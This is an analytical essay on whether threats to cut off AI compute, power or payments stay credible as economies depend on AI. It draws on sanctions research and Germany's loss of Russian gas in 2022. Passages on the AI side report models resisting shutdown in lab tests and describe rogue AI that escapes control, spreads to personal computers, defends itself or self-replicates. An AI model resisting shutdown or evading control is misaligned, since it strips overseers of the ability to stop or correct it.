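# The self-inflicted cost of cutting off AI that an economy depends on

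## The threat to cut off AI, and why its cost to the sender matters

AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity and money. Suppliers can stop providing these, or threaten to stop unless the system or the company behind it behaves differently. States and large customers put the same kind of pressure on one another with embargoes, boycotts and cancelled contracts. A cut-off means withholding some or all of someone's compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run), power, payments or trade. When the target provides something useful, some of the harm falls on whoever ordered the cut-off. For example, if hospitals and tax offices do their work with an AI service, stopping the service stops some of their work too.

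A café buys all its bread from one bakery. The deliveries keep coming late, so the owner threatens to stop ordering. The café is the sender, the party that threatens a cut-off or carries it out. The bakery is the target, the party the sender wants to influence. If the café stops ordering, the bakery loses a customer, but the café can't make sandwiches, and the sales it loses are its self-inflicted cost. A credible threat is one that the target has reason to expect the sender to carry out if the target does not comply. If the baker thinks the café would not last a week without bread, the deliveries will go on being late. Now suppose another bakery opens across the street. The café has a fallback, meaning another supplier, an older system or human labour that can take over when a service stops. The owner could always have stopped ordering, but would now lose much less by doing so, and the baker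 starts delivering on time.

### What an AI system needs, and who can withhold it

Compute is the most tangible input. A large model runs in data centres full of specialised chips, and its access to them depends on the manufacturers, the governments that license chip exports, the cloud companies that rent out data centres, and the firm that operates the model, which can stop running it. Electricity comes from a utility or an on-site plant, and a government may have the legal power to order a disconnection. Cutting the power is harder than it sounds, though. *Can’t we just unplug it?*, an essay by Oliver Sourbut informed by work in software engineering, describes teams that plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines.

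Money reaches an AI system only through people. Customers pay subscriptions, investors cover losses, and banks and card networks carry the payments. Any of them can stop. The system owns nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs can claim neither legal protections nor powers under today's law. When an AI agent books a flight, it spends from an account that belongs to a person or a company.

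A supplier has leverage over an AI only if it controls a chokepoint, meaning an input that the AI cannot get elsewhere, or belongs to a coalition that controls the input jointly. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI as two parties that bargain over resources. In the model, if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. If one cloud company pulls out, for example, it loses the rent and a competitor gains a tenant. It is therefore a little misleading to say that humanity can cut off AI, because that power belongs to particular organizations, such as a utility, ministry or chip company.

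### The system or the firm behind it

People who talk about cutting off AI may want to change what a company does or what the AI system itself does.

A cut-off aimed at a company is an ordinary sanction. The company has revenue to lose and managers who can estimate the damage and decide whether to give in. Shutting off the model is a way to put pressure on them. In Mohseni's terms, if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party to the bargain is the people who control it.

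Threatening to cut off the AI system itself requires more of the target, which must foresee the cut-off and be willing to change course to avoid it. The threat can work whether or not the system minds being off, as long as it acts as if it pursues goals and can anticipate what others will do. Salib and Goldstein call this ability to anticipate others strategic reasoning, and they think current models already have it to a significant degree. They treat the AI, not its owner, as the other party in the negotiation, and they sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which its operator could turn off instantly, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it, in which case threatening to withhold supplies would have no effect. Threatening the system makes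 most sense in the wide range between, where it still needs its supplies and has some chance of escaping human control.

In laboratory tests, some leading models have resisted shutdown, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), although clearer instructions on how to shut down removed the resistance entirely in three of them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need the capacity to shut down a data centre that runs a rogue AI, one that operates outside its owners' control. That would be relatively straightforward if the system stayed inside data centres. The paper leaves open whether a shutdown is feasible if the system has spread to personal computers, and its suggestions for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid. The self-inflicted cost would then include the loss of everything else on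 those parts of the grid. However, this is a plan for stopping a system, which a sender can do without first trying to bargain with it.

In every real case so far, the cut-off was aimed at a firm or did not involve AI. Italy blocked ChatGPT in a dispute with OpenAI, and the Pentagon removed Claude in a dispute with Anthropic. The cases of Russian gas and Russian aluminium concerned commodities. Operators do switch models off, but when OpenAI retired GPT-4, it did so as a routine matter and had not threatened the model to change its behaviour.

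The sender loses the same services whether it means to discipline the model or the company, so the hospital's software is down in either case. The target's reaction may differ, however. A company under pressure has lawyers, creditors and competitors, and there is a long record of how companies respond to sanctions, but no such record exists for AI systems.

### Reliance, cost, belief

The worry is that a threat to cut off AI services will stop working once people and firms rely on them heavily enough. The more they rely on these services, the more a cut-off costs the sender, and at some point the cost is so high that the target no longer expects the sender to go through with it.

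In this argument the off switch works, whereas most discussion of AI that nobody can turn off tends to be about systems that hide, copy themselves or fight back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough, because people can be able to stop a system and still be under strong pressure to keep it running. This could be true even of a system with no goals, as it is of a water main.

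Reliance on AI makes a cut-off costly only where the alternatives are poor. A firm that can switch among three interchangeable models relies heavily on AI but very little on any one supplier. OpenAI could retire GPT-4 without much trouble because newer models could replace it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Even when a cut-off would be very costly to the sender, the target may still believe the threat, because the sender might lose even more by backing down.

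A threat that nobody carries out can still affect the terms on which the parties settle, and here Mohseni's model has something more exact to offer. In bargaining theory each side's position depends on its disagreement point, which is what it would have if no agreement came about. For humans Mohseni writes this as

d_H = (1 − δ) b_H

where b_H is how well off people were before AI and δ is the fraction of that which they would lose in a breakdown. If δ is 0, people go back to life as it was before AI. If δ is 0.3, they keep only seventy per cent of it. Mohseni proves that a higher δ never gets humans a larger share of resources in the agreement, and can get them a smaller one.

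Mohseni considers losses from fighting, or from AI that competes with people for land, energy and materials. A decayed fallback would enter the formula in the same place. An economy that has closed its old offices and no longer employs anyone who knew how to run them ends up worse off when the AI stops than it was before it adopted AI. The model treats all of humanity as one bargainer for this result and is highly stylised, so it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

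### Where the argument came from

The idea is much older than computers. In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler, under the name Cellarius, sent a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, a letter known as *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler called for the destruction of every machine, and argued that if people thought this impossible under present conditions, that proved their servitude had already begun. He also noted that machines, in turn, relied on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But "impossible" overstates the difficulty. A country could have scrapped its steam engines in 1863. It would have done itself dreadful harm, but it could still have weighed that harm against the alternative.

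The modern version comes from *Industrial Society and Its Future*, the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. The Washington Post published it in September 1995 after Kaczynski promised to stop the violence in exchange. Ray Kurzweil quoted a passage from it in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers learn who wrote it only when they turn the page. Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, got part of the book before publication when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, and this passage troubled him more than the rest. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired, quotes it at length. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but admitted, with evident discomfort, that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

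Kaczynski described people drifting into dependence on machines, without deliberately handing over power or having the machines seize it. People let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until people can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then they cannot just switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide".

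Kaczynski already describes how reliance grows and how switching the system off becomes more harmful. He also explains that the fallback disappears because the people who used to do the work lose the ability to do it. But he imagines a single system with a single switch, and the only outcome he considers for using it is death. A government today would more likely be deciding whether to do without one company's model for a few months, with consequences somewhere between a nuisance and a recession.

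Sourbut's essay grew out of a visit to Britain's foreign ministry, where officials wanted to know whether they could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. The essay lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug, and any one of them may be enough if it is strong enough. A system may gain power too fast for anyone to react (rapidity), or without anyone noticing (imperceptibility). It may have no single point of failure (robustness). It may act against people who try to unplug it (defence), or it may copy itself and grow (expansionism). The sixth property is dependence, which means that some or all of the people concerned benefit from keeping the system running despite the harm it does.

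Sourbut explains dependence with the phrase "too big to fail". People who say this of a bank usually mean that its collapse would do substantial damage to other things they value, and the same holds for power generation, telecoms and supply chains. Such damage makes unplugging an AI system less attractive. It would also fall on particular people, who have a reason to work against the unplugging if it threatens their livelihood, comfort or way of life. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug the system.

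The café owner who makes the threat also loses the takings, but in a country these are different people. A minister can order a cut-off whose costs fall on exporters or clinics, which will lobby against it, and the target may count on that. A self-inflicted cost is therefore a loss to the sender's whole side, and who bears it can matter as much as the total. The people best placed to make the threat may also have the least reason to make it. Mohseni computes an example in which a small group controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares about nobody, that group stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent of people. The rest of the population needs an AI that cares about it much earlier.

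Of the six properties, Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble soonest, and thought emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic need. Developers who compete for market share have a reason to encourage dependence. Sourbut suggested either avoiding dependence on unproven systems or planning in advance how to relieve the harm from a necessary shutdown, which amounts to maintaining a fallback. Sourbut did not discuss the last step of the argument, that the target would not believe the threat, but it follows easily enough if the target can see who would be hurt and how badly.

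Butler, Kaczynski and Sourbut all reasoned without any measurement of the cost. Nobody has yet cut off AI that a whole economy depends on, so the best available evidence comes from past cut-offs, in which senders had to consider their own losses when deciding.

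## When a threat that also hurts the sender is believed

Economists and political scientists study such decisions as games, in which each side chooses based on what it expects the other to do. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) describes the game most of them use. The sender makes a demand and threatens to stop some economic exchange unless the target complies. If the target complies, trade goes on as before. If the target refuses, the sender must either carry out the threat, which hurts both sides, or back down. In some versions, the target can also give in after the cut-off has started.

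Suppose a tax office depends on one company's AI model, and the company keeps copies of taxpayers' records to train its next model. The government demands that the company stop copying the records and threatens to cancel the contract. The company refuses. If the game ends with the government's next move, cancelling would disrupt the tax office and gain nothing, since the company would have no later chance to change its behaviour, so the government would rather back down. The company can predict this, so it has no reason to believe the threat.

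In a real dispute, the company can still change its mind next month, and the government can still reinstate the contract. Eaton and Engers (1992) found in *Sanctions* that a sender can win concessions with sanctions that harm both sides. The threat alone may be enough if the sender's actions depend on how the target behaves afterwards. How much the target concedes still depends on how much the sanctions would hurt each side, even if the sender never imposes them.

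Iacoviello's (2025) survey *International Economic Sanctions* explains that in Eaton and Engers's model the outcome depends on relative toughness, meaning each side's patience and ability to bear losses. The target must also believe that the sanctions will end if it complies. A company that expects to lose the contract either way might as well keep the records. Salib and Goldstein see the same difficulty with AI systems, since threatening a further penalty has no effect on an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down.

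### How large a loss is worth taking

A simple condition, much cruder than Eaton and Engers's model, shows when carrying out the threat makes sense. Let c be the one-time cost of the cut to the sender's side, and h the harm each month that compliance would end. Let q be the chance that the cut secures lasting compliance. The monthly discount factor d is what a loss of one dollar next month counts for today, so a patient government has a d close to 1. If the government backs down, the harm continues from next month onwards, and its value today is

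h·d + h·d² + h·d³ + … = h·d/(1 − d)

Carrying out the threat costs c for certain and has a chance q of preventing all of that harm. It therefore pays if

c ≤ q·h·d/(1 − d)

Suppose the copying does 2 million dollars of harm a month, the cut has an even chance of working, and d is 0.95. The future harm then amounts to 38 million today, so the government should be willing to lose at most half of that, or 19 million. A threatened cut that costs 10 million is therefore credible, but one that costs 50 million wouldn't be even if it were certain to work, because ending the harm is worth only 38 million.

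Suppose the government moves only a tenth of the tax office's work to another supplier, at a cost of 5 million. This threat is credible again if it is just as likely to secure compliance. It may be less likely to, because the company also loses less, but the smaller cut needs only about a 13 per cent chance of success to be worth making.

The ceiling depends heavily on patience. If d is 0.99, the ceiling rises from 19 million to 99 million, and the cut that costs 50 million becomes credible. A minister who expects to leave office in six months and ignores everything after that has a ceiling of about 5 million.

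The condition covers only the sender's side of the decision. A company that fully expects the government to cancel will still refuse if the records are worth more to it than the contract.

### The threats that leave no trace

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that "a successful threat is one that is not carried out." *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg, 2008), a dissertation on sanction threats, opens with this line. It is hard to judge from the historical record how well threats work, because a target that would give in to sanctions has good reason to give in earlier and avoid the losses. The sanctions that governments impose are therefore mostly the difficult cases, where the target was ready to hold out or thought the sender was bluffing.

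Drezner explains that nobody imposes sanctions in the simplest version of the game, where both sides know everything about each other and can split the disputed issue however they like, because the sender threatens only when it knows the target will comply. Theorists have offered several reasons why governments do impose sanctions. A target may pretend to be more determined than it is, either side may be unable to commit to a bargain, or the issue may be impossible to divide.

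When Drezner wrote, the standard dataset put the success rate of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 at 34 per cent, but only five of its 116 cases had ended at the threat stage. Drezner instead collected 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where officials follow a set procedure and announce their threats. The United States never imposed the sanctions in 69 per cent of them. Two thirds of those disputes ended in significant concessions, compared with 42 per cent of the disputes in which it did impose sanctions. The contrast was sharpest for labour standards, where the United States succeeded in 58 per cent of the disputes that ended without sanctions and in none of the seven with sanctions. For the environment, the success rates were 92 per cent without sanctions and 53 per cent with them. Many of the targets that held out in environmental disputes had apparently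 taken the threat for a bluff, and gave way within days of the sanctions taking effect.

A later and larger collection, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data (TIES), covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and gives a less favorable picture. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) used the 625 threats for which TIES had the necessary information.

| | Drezner | Morgan and Kobayashi |
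|---|---|---|
| Threats | 195 | 625 |
| Target gave in before any sanctions | 90 | 134 |
| No sanctions and no significant concession | 45 | 206 |
| Sender imposed sanctions | 60 | 285 |
| Target gave in after sanctions began | 25 | 93 |

Measured in Drezner's way, the success rate in the larger sample is 39 per cent for disputes that ended without sanctions and 33 per cent for those in which the sender imposed them. The gap that Drezner found, 25 percentage points, shrinks to about seven. Drezner's point about the biased sample still holds, but American trade and environmental disputes seem to exaggerate how well threats work in general. When a target refused, the sender failed to follow through in 42 per cent of cases, so a target that suspects a bluff is often right. (A few of these disputes may have ended in a negotiated settlement, which Morgan and Kobayashi's main count does not include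 as a success.)

Neither dataset includes threats that a government considered but never made. Drezner notes in passing that a sender may not make a threat because it expects to fail. A loss of leverage over AI companies could therefore be hard to detect, because officials who know that nobody would believe their threats will stop making them, and there will be no failed threats to count.

### What the data show about each side's costs

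TIES includes estimates of how much each threatened sanction would have cost the sender and the target, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 3 (severe). The coders took the estimates from news reports and other accounts of the dispute.

The cost to the target clearly affects whether a threat succeeds. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) examined 280 disputes that ended at the threat stage. Each step up the scale of cost to the target multiplied the odds of success by almost six.

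The evidence on the sender's cost is weaker. Morgan and Kobayashi tested a model in which some targets give in once sanctions begin, others never do, and the sender can't tell which kind it faces. A target that would eventually give in may refuse at first, hoping that the sender will mistake it for a stubborn one and drop the matter. This gamble is more tempting when sanctions would cost the sender more, so threats of such sanctions should fail more often. These threats did fail more often, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Morgan and Kobayashi accounted for trade ties, alliances, forms of government and the clarity of the demand.

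The effect would be hard to find because governments mostly threaten sanctions that would cost them little. The expected cost to the sender averaged 1.06 on the three-point scale, so at most about fifty of the 875 cases with an estimate can have been rated above minor. This is what one would expect if governments know that costly threats don't work. It also means that sixty years of data contain hardly any threats like shutting off a service that a whole economy runs on.

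Most of Morgan and Kobayashi's other predictions also failed. For example, they predicted that threats would succeed more often when the issue mattered more to the sender, but in the data they succeeded less often. Morgan and Kobayashi draw a more radical conclusion from these failures. They suspect that senders and targets pay very little attention to each other, and suggest studying sanctions as a form of law enforcement to which individual firms adjust. But their measures are crude. They counted an issue as important to the sender if it concerned security, and such issues usually matter a lot to the target too. The results are a reason not to treat the game as a description of how governments behave, but they do not show that a government will readily accept ruinous losses, or that its target will expect it to.

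### Making a costly threat believable

Every year in the 1990s, when China's normal trading privileges came up for renewal, the United States threatened to withdraw them unless China improved its record on human rights. American companies lobbied hard against withdrawal. A business council estimated that it could eliminate 100,000 American jobs, and President Clinton had promised to make employment the first priority. China did not yield, and the United States never followed through. In 1994 Clinton stopped tying trade to human rights, and in 2000 the privileges became permanent.

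Kleinberg argues that episodes like this also make a government's later threats less credible, because other countries judge from its record whether it is bluffing. Walentek and colleagues found support for this in the TIES data, where each step up a three-point scale of past commitment to sanctions doubled the odds that a threat would succeed. A sender that expects to make more threats later may therefore have a reason to carry one out even if that does it more harm than good in the current dispute.

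Schelling's best-known advice was to make backing down harder. A sender can stake its reputation in public, sign a contract with a penalty clause, or hand the decision to someone who has no discretion. In the tax office example, any loss from backing down raises the 19 million ceiling by the same amount, so the cut that costs 50 million becomes credible if backing down would cost the government at least 31 million. Governments may find it hard to create a loss that large with words. Walentek and colleagues found no sign that democracies' threats succeeded more often, although they should if voters punish leaders for empty threats.

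Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones. A government that won't cancel the whole contract may well move one department off the AI this month and another the next. Each step harms the government little enough to be credible, and each one it takes makes the next easier to believe. Doing this with data centres and power supplies is mostly an engineering problem.

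But small steps give the target time to adapt. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted Italy's credit and banned sales of military parts, but it did not restrict oil, partly because its members feared for their own economies. As Iacoviello recounts, Italy stockpiled, cut back and found other trade routes, and the sanctions did not stop the invasion. In the condition, a smaller cut lowers c but can also lower q.

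A third idea of Schelling's is the threat that leaves something to chance. A sender that would never knowingly choose a disaster can still take a step that might lead to one. Suppose the government refers the company's contract to an independent regulator, which has a one in five chance of ordering the whole service to stop. A stop would cost 50 million, so the expected cost of the referral is 10 million, which the government can credibly threaten to bear. The threat works only if the government really gives up control of the decision and accepts a one in five chance that the tax office stops working.

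### Who depends on whom

Dependence can also give the sender power, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can interrupt trade has power over any partner that would find the trade hard to replace. Hirschman described how Germany in the 1930s built up trade with small countries in south-eastern Europe. It became a very large customer for each of them, while each supplied only a small share of Germany's imports.

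If an AI company has plenty of other customers, a government that relies on it is in the same position as those small countries. The government's threat to cancel is weak, and the company can threaten in return, for instance, to withdraw the model unless the government drops its demand.

Heavy use alone does not put a government in this position. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, meaning how much a disruption hurts before anyone can respond, from vulnerability, meaning how much it still hurts after people have adapted as best they can. Suppose two tax offices each lose 10 million a month when their AI service stops. One has an older system that can take over after a month, so the cut costs it 10 million. The other needs five months to build a replacement, so it loses about 45 million at the same discount factor as before. Only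 the office with the older system can make a credible threat, even though the two look identical on the first day. In a real dispute, it is hard to know in advance which kind of economy one has, as Germany found with Russian gas in 2022.

A serious objection to the idea that reliance destroys leverage is that the company relies on the government too. If an economy spends heavily on one company's AI, that company may have built data centres and borrowed money based on those sales, and a cut-off could ruin it. The finding on target cost in the TIES data suggests that this potential loss matters a lot.

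In the condition, a target with more to lose raises q, the chance that the cut will work. But q can't rise above 1, so in the example the ceiling can't go above 38 million however desperate the company is, while the cost of the cut has no such limit. The objection is right about moderate reliance, where the company's fear of losing its customer can outweigh the customer's own losses. It fails at very high reliance if the cost of stopping has grown faster than the harm from the company's behaviour. That harm may also grow with reliance, since a model that handles every tax return can do more damage than one that handles a few.

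### Would trade with AI systems weaken the human threat?

Salib and Goldstein apply the idea of mutual dependence to AI systems. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which humans and AIs can each either attack or ignore the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

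Their remedy is to let AIs own property, sue for damages and make enforceable contracts. An AI might, for example, develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep making deals as long as neither has attacked. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

This calculation assumes that a deal in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general just increase the number of deals required, but that is true only if the two sides are patient enough. With one deal a month and a monthly discount factor of 0.95, an endless series of deals is worth 60, and attacking remains far more attractive. For trading to match attacking at the same discount factor, there would have to be about three deals a day. That is a small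 number if, as Salib and Goldstein expect, such contracts run into the billions. Even then, each side will refrain from attacking only if it expects the other to do the same, because being attacked while trading still leaves it with nothing.

The argument draws on evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results suggest that trade discourages violence, but they provide little evidence about whether either side can still pressure the other.

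Trade prevents conflict in this model because both sides would lose the benefits of future deals. For humans, that loss is part of the cost of a cut-off. If trade with AIs is worth $3 million a month to people, and the other numbers are the same as in the tax office example, suspending trade for one month costs $3 million, far below the ceiling of $19 million. Ending trade permanently costs $60 million, more than the $38 million that ending the harm for certain would be worth. The threat to end trade permanently therefore loses its credibility, and the more valuable the trade is, the sooner this happens.

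People can still credibly threaten to withhold an AI's computing time for the next month, and this threat may even become more effective. An AI that earns computing time every month has something to lose, unlike one that expects to be shut down whatever it does. Salib and Goldstein propose to use this incentive by recognising an AI's contracts and property only as long as it does not use its resources to become more capable of harming people. For ordinary disputes this looks like a good exchange, since people give up the threat of complete shutdown, which they would rarely want to carry out, and gain one they can use repeatedly. Complete shutdown would remain a credible threat only against very great harm, such as an attack on people.

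This depends on people having something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting people if human labour became worthless to AIs, or if humans and AIs competed for the same scarce resource. An AI short of energy, for example, would rather not share electricity with human workers. People might still rely heavily on AI at that point, and only they would have something to lose.

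Even when both sides would lose from a conflict, they may fail to agree. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the same kind of bargaining model and argues that two familiar causes of war would be especially severe between humans and AI. People would find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and its abilities could grow so quickly that neither side could rely on the other's promises.

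A shift in power also affects the timing of a threat. Salib and Goldstein point out that a side that is stronger now but expects to weaken has a reason to strike early. Growing reliance gives a government the same reason to act early. If the cost of cancelling the tax office's contract starts at 10 million and rises by 1 million a month, it passes the 19 million ceiling in the tenth month. A company that knows this can agree to talks, ask for more time and keep copying the records until the cost passes the ceiling.

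## Germany and Russian gas, 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Germany was buying about 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia. The gas heated homes, ran power stations and supplied factories with heat and raw material. Russian gas arrived through pipelines, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied natural gas (LNG), so it could not simply order a cargo from elsewhere, as it could with oil or coal.

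Some people called on Germany to stop buying Russian gas at once. Russia was paying for the war partly with its energy export earnings, so an embargo would have left it with less money for fighting whether or not it gave in. Germany would have been the sender and Russia the target, and the damage to Germany from losing the gas would have been its self-inflicted cost.

### The embargo that Germany did not impose

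Less than two weeks after the invasion, Rüdiger Bachmann, Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and six other economists published *What If?* (2022). They estimated that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would lower German output by 1 to 3 per cent in the first year, compared with what it would otherwise have been. Germany had been through recessions of that size before.

Others expected far worse. Martin Brudermüller, the chief executive of the chemical company BASF, asked in a newspaper interview whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on a talk show that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that don't really work. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations put the loss at between 6 and nearly 13 per cent.

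*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reviews this debate and compares the forecasts, including estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank) and a survey of academic economists.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| *What If?* | 1 to 3 per cent |
| Three IMF studies | up to 3 per cent |
| Most academic economists in an April survey | up to 5 per cent |
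| Bundesbank | 5.1 per cent |
| IMK, a think tank financed by trade unions | 6 per cent |
| Tom Krebs, in a study that the trade union federation paid for | 8 or 12 per cent, depending on the scenario |
| Prognos, in a study that a business association paid for | 12.7 per cent |

Moll and colleagues think the high estimates served a political purpose by making every estimate look unreliable, so that politicians could set economists' advice aside and listen to company bosses. Jörg Kukies, who headed the economics division in Scholz's office, said nobody would ever be able to determine whether the effect was 2 or 10 per cent.

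However, some high estimates came from people with no obvious stake. *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System* (Krebs, 2023) cites a 2022 simulation by the research institutes that prepare joint economic forecasts for the German government. In their worst case, Germany ran short of gas and losses reached 8 to 10 per cent. These figures describe the deepest point of the simulated crisis, so they are not directly comparable with a forecast for a whole year.

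The government mostly asked industry what an embargo would do. This was reasonable, since companies know their own plants, but the companies it asked had bet heavily on Russian gas and wanted to keep buying it. Four weeks after Brudermüller's interview, BASF's managers told investors that they could cut their gas use by up to half without stopping production. Tarek Hassan, an economist who commented on Moll and colleagues' paper, searched what 190 listed German companies had told investors. Even at the height of the crisis, gas supply made up only about 2 per cent of their mentions of risk, far less than inflation. Jason Furman, a former adviser to President Obama, recalled that in 2014 the head of a large oil company told him American sanctions on Russia would destroy the company, then assured investors a week later that the sanctions would have no effect on it.

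Germany kept buying Russian gas. Nobody had measured what an embargo would cost, and forecasts differed by a factor of ten, but Germany ruled one out because it feared an economic collapse. Russia therefore never had to judge whether a German threat to stop buying was credible.

### Russia stops the gas itself

Russia began using gas as leverage before the war. In the summer of 2021 its gas monopoly, Gazprom, withheld almost a fifth of the usual pipeline flow to Europe. It also controlled several storage sites in Germany, including the largest, at Rehden, and deliberately kept them nearly empty. Stored gas is the first fallback when a pipeline stops, so this left Germany more vulnerable when the war began. The wholesale price of gas rose from below 20 euros per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to nearly 150 in December.

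At the end of March 2022 President Putin decreed that customers must pay for gas in roubles, although their contracts said otherwise. European governments hesitated to tell their companies whether to comply. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria after they refused. In June it reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany, to 40 per cent, and later to about 20 per cent. Meanwhile, Russia offered to open a second pipeline, Nord Stream 2, if Germany wanted to avoid a gas crisis. On 31 August Gazprom stopped Nord Stream 1 completely, and four weeks later underwater explosions destroyed it.

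Russia's threat to cut off gas seems to have achieved more before Russia carried it out. Moll and colleagues recount that many observers thought Germany was holding back on sanctions and on help for Ukraine partly because it feared losing its gas. By September Germany had lost the gas anyway. After the pipeline was destroyed, Russia could no longer offer to turn it back on.

At first, cutting supplies also cost Russia less than an embargo would have cost Germany. When buyers cannot quickly do without something, they bid up its price, so a seller can deliver less and earn more. Russia's export revenues reached a record in 2022. Russia had the kind of power over a dependent partner that Hirschman described, but only until Germany found gas elsewhere.

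### How Germany got through the winter

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of what it had normally used in those months. It also needed an extra 10 per cent to fill its storage, partly because Gazprom had left the sites empty. Additional imports from other countries covered 33 per cent, and Germans used about 20 per cent less gas than before. (These figures are rounded and don't add up exactly.)

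Norway provided almost half of the additional imports. Much of the rest was LNG that arrived through Belgium, the Netherlands and France. Germany hurried to build its own LNG terminals, but the first opened only in mid-December. Together, the German terminals contributed about 3 per cent of normal consumption.

James Hamilton, an economist who studies oil shocks, thinks the most important adjustment happened outside Germany. Before the war, Germany passed much of its imported gas on to its neighbours. Its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, but it also exported much less, so the net loss was only about 2 billion. Its neighbours bought gas elsewhere or used less, and gas consumption across the European Union fell by 18 per cent. Georg Zachmann, who co-wrote *The Power of Substitution*, accepted that Germany would have suffered greatly on its own.

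German industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent, and households and small businesses cut theirs by 17 per cent. Power stations cut theirs by only 2 per cent, because they had to make up for hydropower lost to drought and for French nuclear reactors that were out of service.

The most pessimistic forecasts assumed that shortages would cascade. If glassmakers ran out of gas, there would be fewer bottles, so drug companies couldn't package medicine and hospitals would run short. Production in the most energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals, paper and metals, fell by almost 20 per cent, but these industries make up only about a sixth of German industrial output, and production in the rest of industry fell only slightly. Companies that needed gas-intensive materials bought them abroad. BASF, for example, made much less ammonia at its main German plant and brought it in from its factories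 elsewhere, including the United States. Making about 300 products uses roughly 90 per cent of German industry's gas, and most of these products are widely traded on world markets.

The government also tried to protect people from high prices without encouraging them to use more gas. It paid the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80 per cent of a household's past consumption. If a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and the price rose from 5 to 25 cents, its annual bill would rise from 500 to 2,500 euros, and the government would pay it 1,040 euros. The payment didn't depend on how much gas the household now used, so turning down the heating still saved it 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour. Under a simple price cap of 12 cents, it would have saved only 12 cents.

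German output grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, but it fell by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

### Why a small amount of flexibility matters so much

Moll and colleagues explain this outcome with a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to the inputs it uses. If the supply of everything except gas stays the same, the formula is

Y = [a·E^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)]^(s/(s−1))

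Y is output and E is the remaining supply of gas, both measured as fractions of their normal level. The cost share a, about 1 per cent in Germany, is spending on gas as a fraction of all production costs. The elasticity of substitution s measures how readily producers can replace gas with other inputs. If s is 0.05 and the price of gas doubles relative to other inputs, producers use only about 3 per cent less gas for each unit of those inputs.

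If s is zero, nothing can replace gas and the formula reduces to Y = E. A 20 per cent cut in gas then reduces output by 20 per cent. It makes no difference that gas is only 1 per cent of costs, because the shortage leaves a fifth of the workers and machines idle.

If s is 0.05, the exponent (s−1)/s is −19, and 0.8 to the power of −19 is about 69. Multiplying this by the cost share of 0.01 gives 0.69, and adding 0.99 gives 1.68. The outer exponent, s/(s−1), is about −0.053, and 1.68 to that power is 0.973, so output falls by only 2.7 per cent.

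Repeating the calculation with other values of s shows how much the result depends on it. The last column assumes that Germany lost 41 per cent of its gas and replaced none of it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output loss if gas falls by 20 per cent | Output loss if gas falls by 41 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 0.02 | 12 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 0.05 | 2.7 per cent | 25 per cent |
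| 0.1 | 0.7 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 1 | 0.2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

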